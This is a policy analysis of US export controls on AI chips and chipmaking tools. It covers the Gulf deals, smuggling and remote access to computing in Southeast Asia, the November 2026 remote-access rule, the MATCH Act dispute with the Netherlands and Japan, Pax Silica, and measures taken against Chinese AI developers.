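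BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with its main requirements until 15 May 2025, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* explains. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce it. BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

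The diplomatic complaint had some basis. The rule put Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states in Tier 2 although they belong to NATO, and put neutral Ireland in Tier 1. Alliances therefore only partly explain the tiers, and the Biden administration was plainly using other criteria as well.

Trump also had his own reason to drop the caps, because keeping them would have left him with much less to offer. He arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement and was about to discuss far more chips than Tier 2 allowed.

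### The Emirates: from Microsoft's investment to a presumption of approval

The Emirates first had to reassure Washington about their links to China. G42, the state-backed technology group, had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to most of the Middle East. G42 then sold its Chinese holdings and began to replace the Huawei equipment.

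In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies made a security agreement that the US and UAE governments had helped to shape. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London, so a private contract served some of the same functions as an export licence.

Microsoft still needed licences for the chips themselves. It says the Biden administration let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the country, and the Trump administration approved another 60,400 in September 2025. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s by TPP. One of the Biden licences reportedly required Microsoft to deny site access to people from arms-embargoed countries.

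Trump enlarged the bargain when he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The two governments announced an AI campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the Emirates agreed to align their security rules with those of the United States and to finance data centres there at least as large as the ones in the Emirates.

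The chips came much more slowly than the headlines implied. The Commerce Department did not approve a large direct sale to G42 until November 2025. That approval covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, about a third of the company's reported annual share. Releasing chips in instalments lets Washington stop the next shipment if it finds a problem with the last.

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was easing export controls for the Emirates. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), most shipments of advanced chips to the country still need a licence, but BIS now presumes it will approve them. No licence is needed if the recipient and every end user are on BIS's list of cleared organisations.

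The Biden administration had offered many countries a similar clearance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply for advance approval, and American suppliers could then ship to approved centres without individual licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure". BIS removed that programme in November 2026 but kept the arrangement for the Emirates.

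All three explanations for Washington's choices can account for part of this. The Emirates reduced the perceived risk when G42 cut its ties with Chinese companies. They also offered a lot of money, including a pledge in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That pledge deserves some scepticism, since $140 billion a year is about a quarter of the Emirates' annual output. Alliance status explains the least, because the United States has no treaty obligation to defend the Emirates.

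The chip decisions may also have had a private motive. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42, had agreed days before the inauguration to buy 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and the timing alone does not show that the purchase influenced the decisions. But the purchase makes it harder to see them as based only on the national interest.

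### Saudi Arabia and the American AI Exports Program

Saudi Arabia is following a similar path but started later. Its state investment fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and Nvidia announced an initial order of 18,000 Blackwell chips. In November, during a visit by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership, and the crown prince raised his country's investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. Commerce approved chips for Humain on the same day as for G42, in the same quantity and with the same security and reporting requirements.

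Trump also named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally. The title makes it easier for Saudi Arabia to buy American arms but does not commit the United States to defend it, so the country still fits the usual definition of a partner state in this field.

Since then the United States has treated the two countries differently. The November 2026 rule preserves the presumption of approval for the Emirates but gives Saudi Arabia none, and the older licence requirement for the Middle East still applies there. One likely reason is that G42 had been giving Washington assurances since 2024. That December, Winter-Levy wrote that Saudi Arabia was expanding joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and had invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Humain's chief executive has since said his company will not buy from Huawei.

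| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main buyer | G42 | Humain |
| First large direct approval | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Investment pledge | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Almost $1 trillion |
| Defence commitment by treaty | None | None |
| Licence review in late 2026 | Presumption of approval, with some buyers exempt | No special treatment in the November rule |

These were individual deals. In July 2025 Trump also ordered Commerce to set up a broader scheme, the American AI Exports Program, to help groups of American companies sell foreign customers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Commerce would choose the packages, and the government's export lenders could help to finance them. In Winter-Levy's terms the programme counts as diffusion, because it is meant to get those customers onto American technology before they choose Chinese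 products.

Commerce asked for public comments on the programme in October 2025. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House officials announced supporting schemes, including one to bring foreign companies into the export packages. By then, seven months after Trump's order, Commerce had not announced a completed package. The chips for G42 and Humain came through ordinary licences, not through the programme. The packages must also comply with export controls, so one Commerce office could promote a sale and another could refuse to license it.

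### Smuggled chips and rented computing

A deal to supply chips on conditions achieves little if Chinese developers end up with the chips or their computing power anyway. Smugglers can move the chips into China. Chinese developers can also rent them where they are, which was often legal before November 2026.

In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is very wide because they combined public reports of smuggling with assumptions about how much goes unreported. If most of the chips were H100s, the middle figure would equal the computing power of about 170,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in all of 2025.

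The Financial Times drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade to conclude in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Dealers were asking nearly $500,000 for a unit of eight B200s. At that price $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, though the total included other models.

Court cases give the firmest evidence but cover the least. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Its government valued the servers at $390 million and suspected that they contained Nvidia chips.

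Trade figures can mislead readers about where chips go. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but it said it shipped less than 2 per cent of its products there, because multinational customers use their Singapore offices to pay for chips that go elsewhere. Some commentators took the 18 per cent figure as a sign of smuggling on a huge scale.

Nobody has published a reliable total for rented computing either, but reporters have documented some deals. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives and used about 300 rented servers to train a model. The paper also found that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Jefferies' estimate of what Nvidia could lose from the November restrictions implies that Chinese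 demand is a large part of the overseas market, but the estimate depends on how many data centres would find other customers.

BIS moved against chip rental in small steps. In May 2025, Mondaq reports, it warned that supplying a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for military use. According to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026. The bill did not become law. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) notes that the guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using their chips for the time being.

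Police in Singapore confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating whether Megaspeed, the local company at the centre of the dispute between Treasury and Commerce, had broken Singapore law. Nvidia said at the time that its own enquiries had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. More than a year passed without a decision before Commerce put the company on the Entity List, and the listing can't bring back any chips that had already gone to China.

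### The rule of November 2026

Under the remote-access rule of 16 November, a data centre can supply Chinese companies with up to 12 million TPP (total processing performance) before it needs a licence. That equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. It also equals about 333 of the newer B200s. INF Tech's Blackwell chips in Indonesia would come to about seven times the limit.

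DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That cluster had 2.7 times the computing power that the rule allows. But the rule limits computing power at any one time, not how long a customer may use it. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. A cluster of 750 H100s could supply that in a little over five months, compared with less than two for DeepSeek's cluster. The rule would slow a company trying to train a model like V3 abroad but wouldn't prevent it, though the best models of 2026 need far more computing.

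A customer might try to rent 700 chips in each of several places. BIS anticipated this by counting the chips in "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight describes these as separate sites networked to work as one pooled resource. Unconnected sites count separately, but they are much less useful for training one large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The rule puts most of the checking on private companies. Before an exporter ships advanced chips to a foreign data centre, it must find out how the data centre vets its customers and whether people or companies in China own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use. The exporter must also warn the buyer that a later change of customers could require a licence, according to the National Law Review's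 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The licence requirement can also apply when chips are used through an intermediary. Suppose a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners rents 5,000 chips and trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The data centre's direct customer is not Chinese, but Holland & Knight's lawyers say that the exporter still needs a licence if it has reason to know about the arrangement. This is a lot to ask of an exporter that may be several contracts away from the person using the chips.

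Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by that date is not enough. Legal 500 points out that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. BIS promised to review each case individually but did not list the factors it would consider, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

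The exemption for recommender systems covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale's lawyers note that it excludes any system that also generates new content. ByteDance could use a Malaysian data centre to choose which videos TikTok users see, but the exemption would no longer apply if the same chips also ran its chatbot.

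BIS also maintains that an older rule already required a licence whenever a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a site's computing power. This interpretation could prove expensive for data-centre operators. BIS told companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. Many companies had understood the older rule to cover only chips that a Chinese company bought or received.

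### Five more countries, and Thailand in particular

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the sale to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can add other countries to the list if the Commerce Secretary designates them. According to the National Law Review, BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. A country can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting a licence by policing its data centres.

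Malaysia had already started responding to American pressure. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American chips. In November 2026, shortly before the rule came out, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Power figures can help reveal diversion, because a data centre that has secretly sent half its chips elsewhere should be using much less electricity.

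Thailand is the strongest evidence against the view that alliances decide who gets chips. It has a defence treaty with the United States, yet a Thai company now faces case-by-case review while an Emirati company enjoys a presumption of approval. Thailand is also treated differently from the Philippines, another treaty ally in the region, which is not on the list.

The risk of diversion explains Thailand's place more easily. The country imports many AI chips and hosts data centres with Chinese customers, while the Philippines is a much smaller market. Still, the Emirates once worried American officials for similar reasons. The Emirates have since negotiated detailed security terms, and they could pay for large projects that American companies wanted. Thailand has had less to offer in both security terms and funding.

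A weaker version of the alliance explanation still holds. Biden's rule let Japan, South Korea and most of Western Europe buy advanced chips without a national cap, and the new country licences do not apply to them either. A treaty therefore seems to help when the ally is also rich, close to Washington and good at enforcing export controls, but it is not enough by itself. A close partnership without a treaty is not enough either. Holland & Knight's lawyers found that Israeli chip designers cannot obtain one of the two approved statuses that let a contract factory make their advanced chips without a new licence.

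### Relying on American operators

Both administrations have tried to make foreign data centres safer by having American companies run them. An American operator knows who its customers are and can cut them off, and American courts can punish it if it lies. This is why Biden's rule gave approved companies a special route and why American firms were to get most of the chips in the reported Emirati deal. It may also be one reason BIS exempted companies with an American parent from the new licences in Southeast Asia and Brazil. Suppliers to these exempt companies must send BIS monthly reports listing each buyer, its ultimate parent, the final destination and the number of chips.

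The separate limit on Chinese customers covers American operators too, because they could also rent to those customers. The same limit applies in the Emirates. A data centre in Abu Dhabi can receive chips without a licence if BIS has cleared everyone involved, but according to Legal 500, it must still follow the restrictions on how it uses them.

An American operator also can't remove the physical risks that worry supporters of control. Saudi agents obtained private data from inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and Winter-Levy reports the concern that such an operation would be easier in Saudi Arabia. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

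Washington has few people to check any of this in person. In 2025 BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the CNAS report on smuggling. Software could help by limiting where a chip could be. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives t milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres, and so cannot be in China.

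Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to locate its chips, which customers could choose to install. If every buyer had to use it, physical smuggling would be much harder to hide. But it would not reveal that a Beijing company was renting a chip in Johor, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be. For rented computing, Washington still depends on what the operator knows about its customers and is willing to report.

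## Allies that supply the inputs and allies that build models

Washington has pressed the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea over what their companies sell to China, and in December 2026 Congress was close to pressing harder. Yet Japan and South Korea also support their own AI development, as do France and Britain, and American companies sell all four countries the chips for it.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict equipment

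Under the October 2022 rule, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could no longer supply China's most advanced chip factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors still could. The US government therefore asked the Dutch and Japanese governments for similar limits. In 2019, the first Trump administration had made a narrower request, urging the Dutch government not to let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

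The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. From 23 July, Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with an easier procedure for exports to 42 friendly destinations. From 1 September, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion machines. These use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which is less precise than EUV, with a film of water under the lens to print finer patterns. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target. Chinese factories had months to buy before the rules took effect, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

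In October 2023, BIS also began to require an American licence for some older ASML immersion machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for those models in September 2024, which let ASML apply to the Dutch government instead of BIS.

The most serious threat came in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Biden administration officials had told allies the United States might apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron if the two companies kept supplying China with advanced technology. When BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. A month later the Dutch government announced new licence requirements for measuring and inspection equipment. Both countries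 kept control of their own exports, partly by restricting them as Washington wanted.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks allies not to fill orders that American companies have to refuse, and names the foreign direct product rule and tariffs as ways to make them comply. South Korea, which never had the exemption, came under similar pressure the next month, when BIS announced that it would end the standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to send American equipment to their factories in China. BIS later gave them yearly licences instead.

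The main remaining gap concerns machines already in China. American companies may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so, even for machines they could not sell there today. This weakens the controls a good deal, because complex machines need frequent repairs and updates. According to Euronext's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*, the American and Dutch governments agree on keeping the tools needed for AI chips out of China, but disagree on whether ASML may sell and service some less advanced ones.

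### The bill to make allies match American rules

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two kinds of restriction in the House version. The first bans sending certain equipment to any buyer in China. An early draft covered immersion DUV machines and very-low-temperature etching tools, but an amendment removed the etching tools. The second applies to all factories of the Chinese companies SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Commerce would by default refuse licences to supply them with equipment, spare parts and technical support.

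These restrictions would be in a statute, so a president could not trade them away as easily as a BIS rule. Commerce would also no longer need to assess each subsidiary of the five companies separately.

Zhang (2026) explains in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version of the bill would require Washington to negotiate with allies first and decide within 150 days of enactment whether the talks had succeeded. Washington could extend the talks by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm American security, Commerce would itself have to apply American restrictions to the allies' equipment. A law enacted in late December 2026 would therefore give The Hague and Tokyo until late May 2027, or late August with the full extension.

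*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill gained support in November after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to add to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that, in a late concession, the bill would no longer ban foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but would require them to get American permission. As of early December the text could still change, since the White House usually lobbies at this stage.

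The Dutch government objects mainly to American law governing Dutch exports. In written answers to parliament in June, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that each country was responsible for its own export rules (Sjoerdsma (2026)). He added that European law requires the Netherlands to treat all countries alike and to judge every application on its merits. A blanket presumption of refusal for China doesn't fit that system, so the government could have difficulty matching the American rule even if it wanted to. On a visit to Washington that month, Sjoerdsma warned against "cooperation by force" (Bits&Chips, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In Beijing on 25 November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said the Dutch aim was to make sure the bill did not pass.

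The Netherlands also has money at stake. ASML expects China to supply about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That looks like a worst case, because it is roughly all of ASML's expected sales to China, or a fifth of the €34 billion to €39 billion in total 2026 sales that the company forecast in January. The minister told parliament in an earlier set of answers, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), that measures this broad could also weaken the market position of chip companies and make trade less predictable.

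ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would push China to develop competing tools faster. Nvidia makes a similar argument about chips, but it is weaker for lithography machines because they are harder to copy and Beijing is trying to replace them anyway.

China could punish ASML for obeying a US order to stop servicing a Chinese factory. Sjoerdsma told parliament that a Chinese decree lets Beijing act against foreign organisations that help to carry out other countries' extraterritorial laws, and that China plans to list such organisations. He would not speculate about what Beijing might do.

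Japan has the same reason to be careful. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened equipment controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needs for cars. The new bill would restrict Tokyo Electron and Nikon, which makes a competing immersion machine. The United States has therefore been asking two allies to accept most of the retaliation for its own policy, and so far has offered them little in return except an exemption from measures it threatened to impose.

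### Pax Silica

The Trump administration also tries to win allies over. On 12 December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a State Department-led coalition to build AI supply chains that depend less on China. The first seven signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to The Korea Times (2025).

The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. According to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, members intend to invest together, protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" and build trusted systems, including data centres and foundation models (general-purpose AI models). The declaration thus encourages members to build their own models.

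Many others have joined since. Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands on 24 June 2026, during the visit on which he lobbied against the MATCH Act. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) lists economic security, jobs and the country's leading role in chips as the reasons. The European Commission signed on behalf of the European Union that week, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By October, Philstar's *Pax Silica* (2026) counted 24 signatory countries, with Taiwan taking part but not signing. The members include the Emirates, Qatar and India, so joining does not require a defence treaty.

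The results are modest so far. At a summit in June 2026 the State Department committed $50 million in aid, which would buy roughly 800 Nvidia B200 chips at the prices smugglers were asking in 2025. It also announced a training programme with Stanford University and a platform called Pax Pass to ease the movement of AI supplies between members, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), which also reports the aid. On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure a "shared endeavor" and plans working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security, but it sets no deadlines or export rules. Most members, including the Netherlands, did not sign.

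Analysts see different purposes in the coalition. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Washington favours allies that control bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as key technologies or scarce materials. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the coalition as an effort to spread American technology and keep Chinese products out. The membership supports both readings. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that is hard to replace, while several newer members, such as Paraguay and El Salvador, are more useful as customers or political supporters.

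Pax Silica has not settled the dispute about equipment. Members promise to protect sensitive technology, but each decides what counts as sensitive and which sales to refuse. The MATCH Act would take part of that decision away from them.

### The programmes in France, South Korea, Japan and Britain

Allied governments want their own AI developers for much the same reasons they want their own defence companies. They worry that an American supplier could raise prices, change its terms or cut them off, and they want models that work well in their own languages. Their programmes remain much smaller than those of the leading American developers and run mostly on American chips.

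| Country | Main effort | Published scale | American inputs | Washington's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a private company with political support | 3,000 Nvidia H200s to train its largest model of 2025 | Chips; American clouds also sell its models | No chip limits; a trade threat in December 2025 |
| South Korea | A state contest between developers | About 530 billion won (under $400 million) | Chips | Technology agreement, October 2025 |
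| Japan | Subsidies for several developers | 387 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) in the 2026 budget, including robotics and data | Chips; SoftBank's partnership with OpenAI | Technology agreement, October 2025 |
| Britain | Public computers and support for start-ups | 5,448 Nvidia chips in its largest public AI computer | Chips; American-owned laboratories and clouds | Technology agreement, September 2025, suspended that December |

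Mistral is the best-known independent developer in Europe. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, which became its largest shareholder. Washington presses ASML harder than any other company over China, but it mostly leaves Mistral alone. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. By comparison, the American developer xAI already had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site in 2025.

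South Korea has the most organised programme. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build models from scratch, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models. Regular evaluations eliminate the weaker teams. Naver, the country's leading search company, was eliminated in January 2026 after the judges objected that its entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced.

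The clearest example of American help is the supply of chips to South Korea. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would provide more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four companies over the following years. If all of them were B200s, their total processing performance would be about 20 per cent higher than that of the 600,000 AI chips Huawei planned to make in 2026. Many will run factories and robots, so the total overstates what the country's model developers will get. Still, the US government let the sale go ahead without conditions, which it probably would not have done if it were worried about South Korean frontier AI.

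Since 2024 Japan's economy ministry has paid for computing time for developers such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI and subsidised SoftBank's data centres. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government planned to support a new national developer with about one trillion yen (some $6 billion) over five years. SoftBank trains its own Japanese-language models but is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so part of Japan's AI industry gains when an American laboratory does well.

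Britain has no comparable national model. It has set aside up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies, and its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025. Google DeepMind, one of the world's strongest laboratories, is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain can therefore host frontier research without testing how Washington would treat an independent British frontier programme.

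### What the technology agreements ask for

The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. The deals promise joint research, cooperation between AI safety institutes and support for exports of American AI technology. None of them limits how large or capable a partner's models may become, or requires American approval before a partner trains one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, but these deals leave each country to run its own programmes.

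The agreements come with commercial expectations. In December 2025 the United States suspended its agreement with Britain because, according to press reports, it was frustrated by slow progress on trade issues, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. In November 2025 South Korea promised, as part of a wider trade deal, that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies.

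Washington has also pressed its partners to put fewer limits on AI development, including their own. The declaration that the State Department promoted at the June 2026 Pax Silica summit favoured growth over restrictions on AI, and Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reports that 35 countries backed the effort.

Trade disputes can limit American tolerance of French AI development. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the European Union kept enforcing its digital rules against American companies. It named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target, alongside companies such as Spotify and the software maker SAP, for reasons unrelated to what Mistral's models could do. Two months later, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had ordered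 diplomats to oppose laws that require companies to keep data inside a country. Such laws can give local cloud and AI providers an advantage over American competitors.

The United States has helped allied programmes through chip sales and mostly ignored their models. When it has objected, it has done so to protect the market for American products.

### Trust in allies or distance from the frontier

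Japan and South Korea each supply inputs and build models, so alliance status alone cannot explain why Washington presses suppliers and tolerates builders. Washington treats the two differently because an ASML or Tokyo Electron machine in Shanghai adds to China's capacity, while a model trained in Seoul on Nvidia chips does not, and the chips earn an American company money.

Two possible reasons for the tolerance remain. Officials may trust allies with frontier AI, or they may not have had to consider whether they do, since no ally has come close to the leading American developers.

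The treatment of China shows that trust matters to some extent. Washington began to deny China advanced chips in October 2022, when Chinese developers were also behind, so trailing is not enough to protect a country from restrictions. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also supports this, since it put no national cap on chips for the closest allies. But it required approved American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, so even close allies were not meant to get most of that power.

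The nuclear record is a good reason to doubt that trust would last. The United States had promised to defend South Korea and Taiwan, yet it coerced both over nuclear weapons before either was close to a bomb.

This early pressure also counts against the idea that distance from the frontier explains everything. If officials saw an allied frontier model as they once saw an allied bomb, they would already be putting conditions on the chips that go to Seoul and Paris. They seem to regard allied AI as an ordinary industry that buys American products and sometimes competes with them. An allied bomb would have made its owner less dependent on Washington and might have led its neighbours to want one. A developer that trains a model on Nvidia chips still depends on Washington for further shipments, though Washington could not take back a model it had already trained.

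Trust therefore explains why the United States supplies chips to an ally that trails it in AI but not to a rival that does. No ally has yet taken the lead, so this explanation is untested in that case. If an allied laboratory did catch up, the nuclear cases suggest that the alliance would give Washington more ways to restrain it, most obviously by limiting its supply of chips.

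## Acting against foreign developers and their released models

After a foreign developer finishes a model, the US government can still hinder the developer's business or discourage Americans from using its products. However, no government can recall a model once the developer has published its weights. By early December 2026, the US government had penalised a few Chinese developers and kept DeepSeek off many government computers, but American companies could still legally download and use Chinese models.

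### Lists, investment limits and bans on use

| Instrument | What it forbids | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending a listed developer anything under US export rules without a licence | Exporters anywhere |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Defense Department contracts with listed companies and, from 2027, purchases of their products through third parties | The Defense Department |
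| Treasury's investment limits | Taking stakes in some Chinese AI developers | American investors and the foreign firms they control |
| Bans on government use | Running DeepSeek's products on official systems | Federal and state agencies and their staff |

BIS put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would have little effect on its business. It was largely right about the effect, as it raised more than $500 million when it listed in Hong Kong a year later and kept releasing strong models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China notes that the government's standards agency, NIST, called Zhipu's latest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

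The listing added little because the chip rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to any Chinese company. It also restricts only exports to the company. Americans may still download what a listed company publishes, although ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as blocking American access to a laboratory's technology.

BIS had listed Chinese AI companies before, including SenseTime and iFlytek in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that publishes its own models. Trade talks then delayed further listings. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration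 held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Commerce made no additions to the list between October 2025 and November 2026.

DeepSeek is one of the clearest cases of acquiescence, because officials examined the company, agreed on a penalty and then chose not to impose it. They tolerated its released models more than its programme as a whole, since DeepSeek still could not legally buy the best American chips.

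On 23 November 2026 BIS added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to its export blacklist, together with Megaspeed. Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Yeni Safak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, points out that BIS described no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. The listing may make it harder for Alibaba to rent computing abroad, but it does not affect the Qwen models Alibaba has already published.

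The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a defence law, imposes no general sanctions. Tencent has been on it since January 2025, yet the Commerce Department still approved chip sales to the company. The Pentagon added Alibaba on 8 June 2026. The list's main effect so far came through a related law, which barred the Pentagon from dealing with companies whose lobbyists also worked for listed firms. Washington's most powerful lobbying firms rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese clients, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. On 26 October a federal judge suspended the restriction for Alibaba because it probably violated the company's constitutional rights to speak and to petition the government, as Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* explains. Alibaba remains on the list and is still contesting its listing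 in court.

Treasury's investment rule took effect in January 2025. It bars Americans from investing in a Chinese developer that builds AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations. Investors in developers of smaller models, down to 10^23 operations, only have to notify Treasury. A common estimate of training operations is:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

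DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit, so an American could probably have invested in DeepSeek in early 2025 after notifying Treasury, unless the military test applied. DeepSeek did not need the money, because its parent, a hedge fund, paid for its work. The rule also exempts most purchases of shares on a stock exchange, so Americans can invest in developers that go public.

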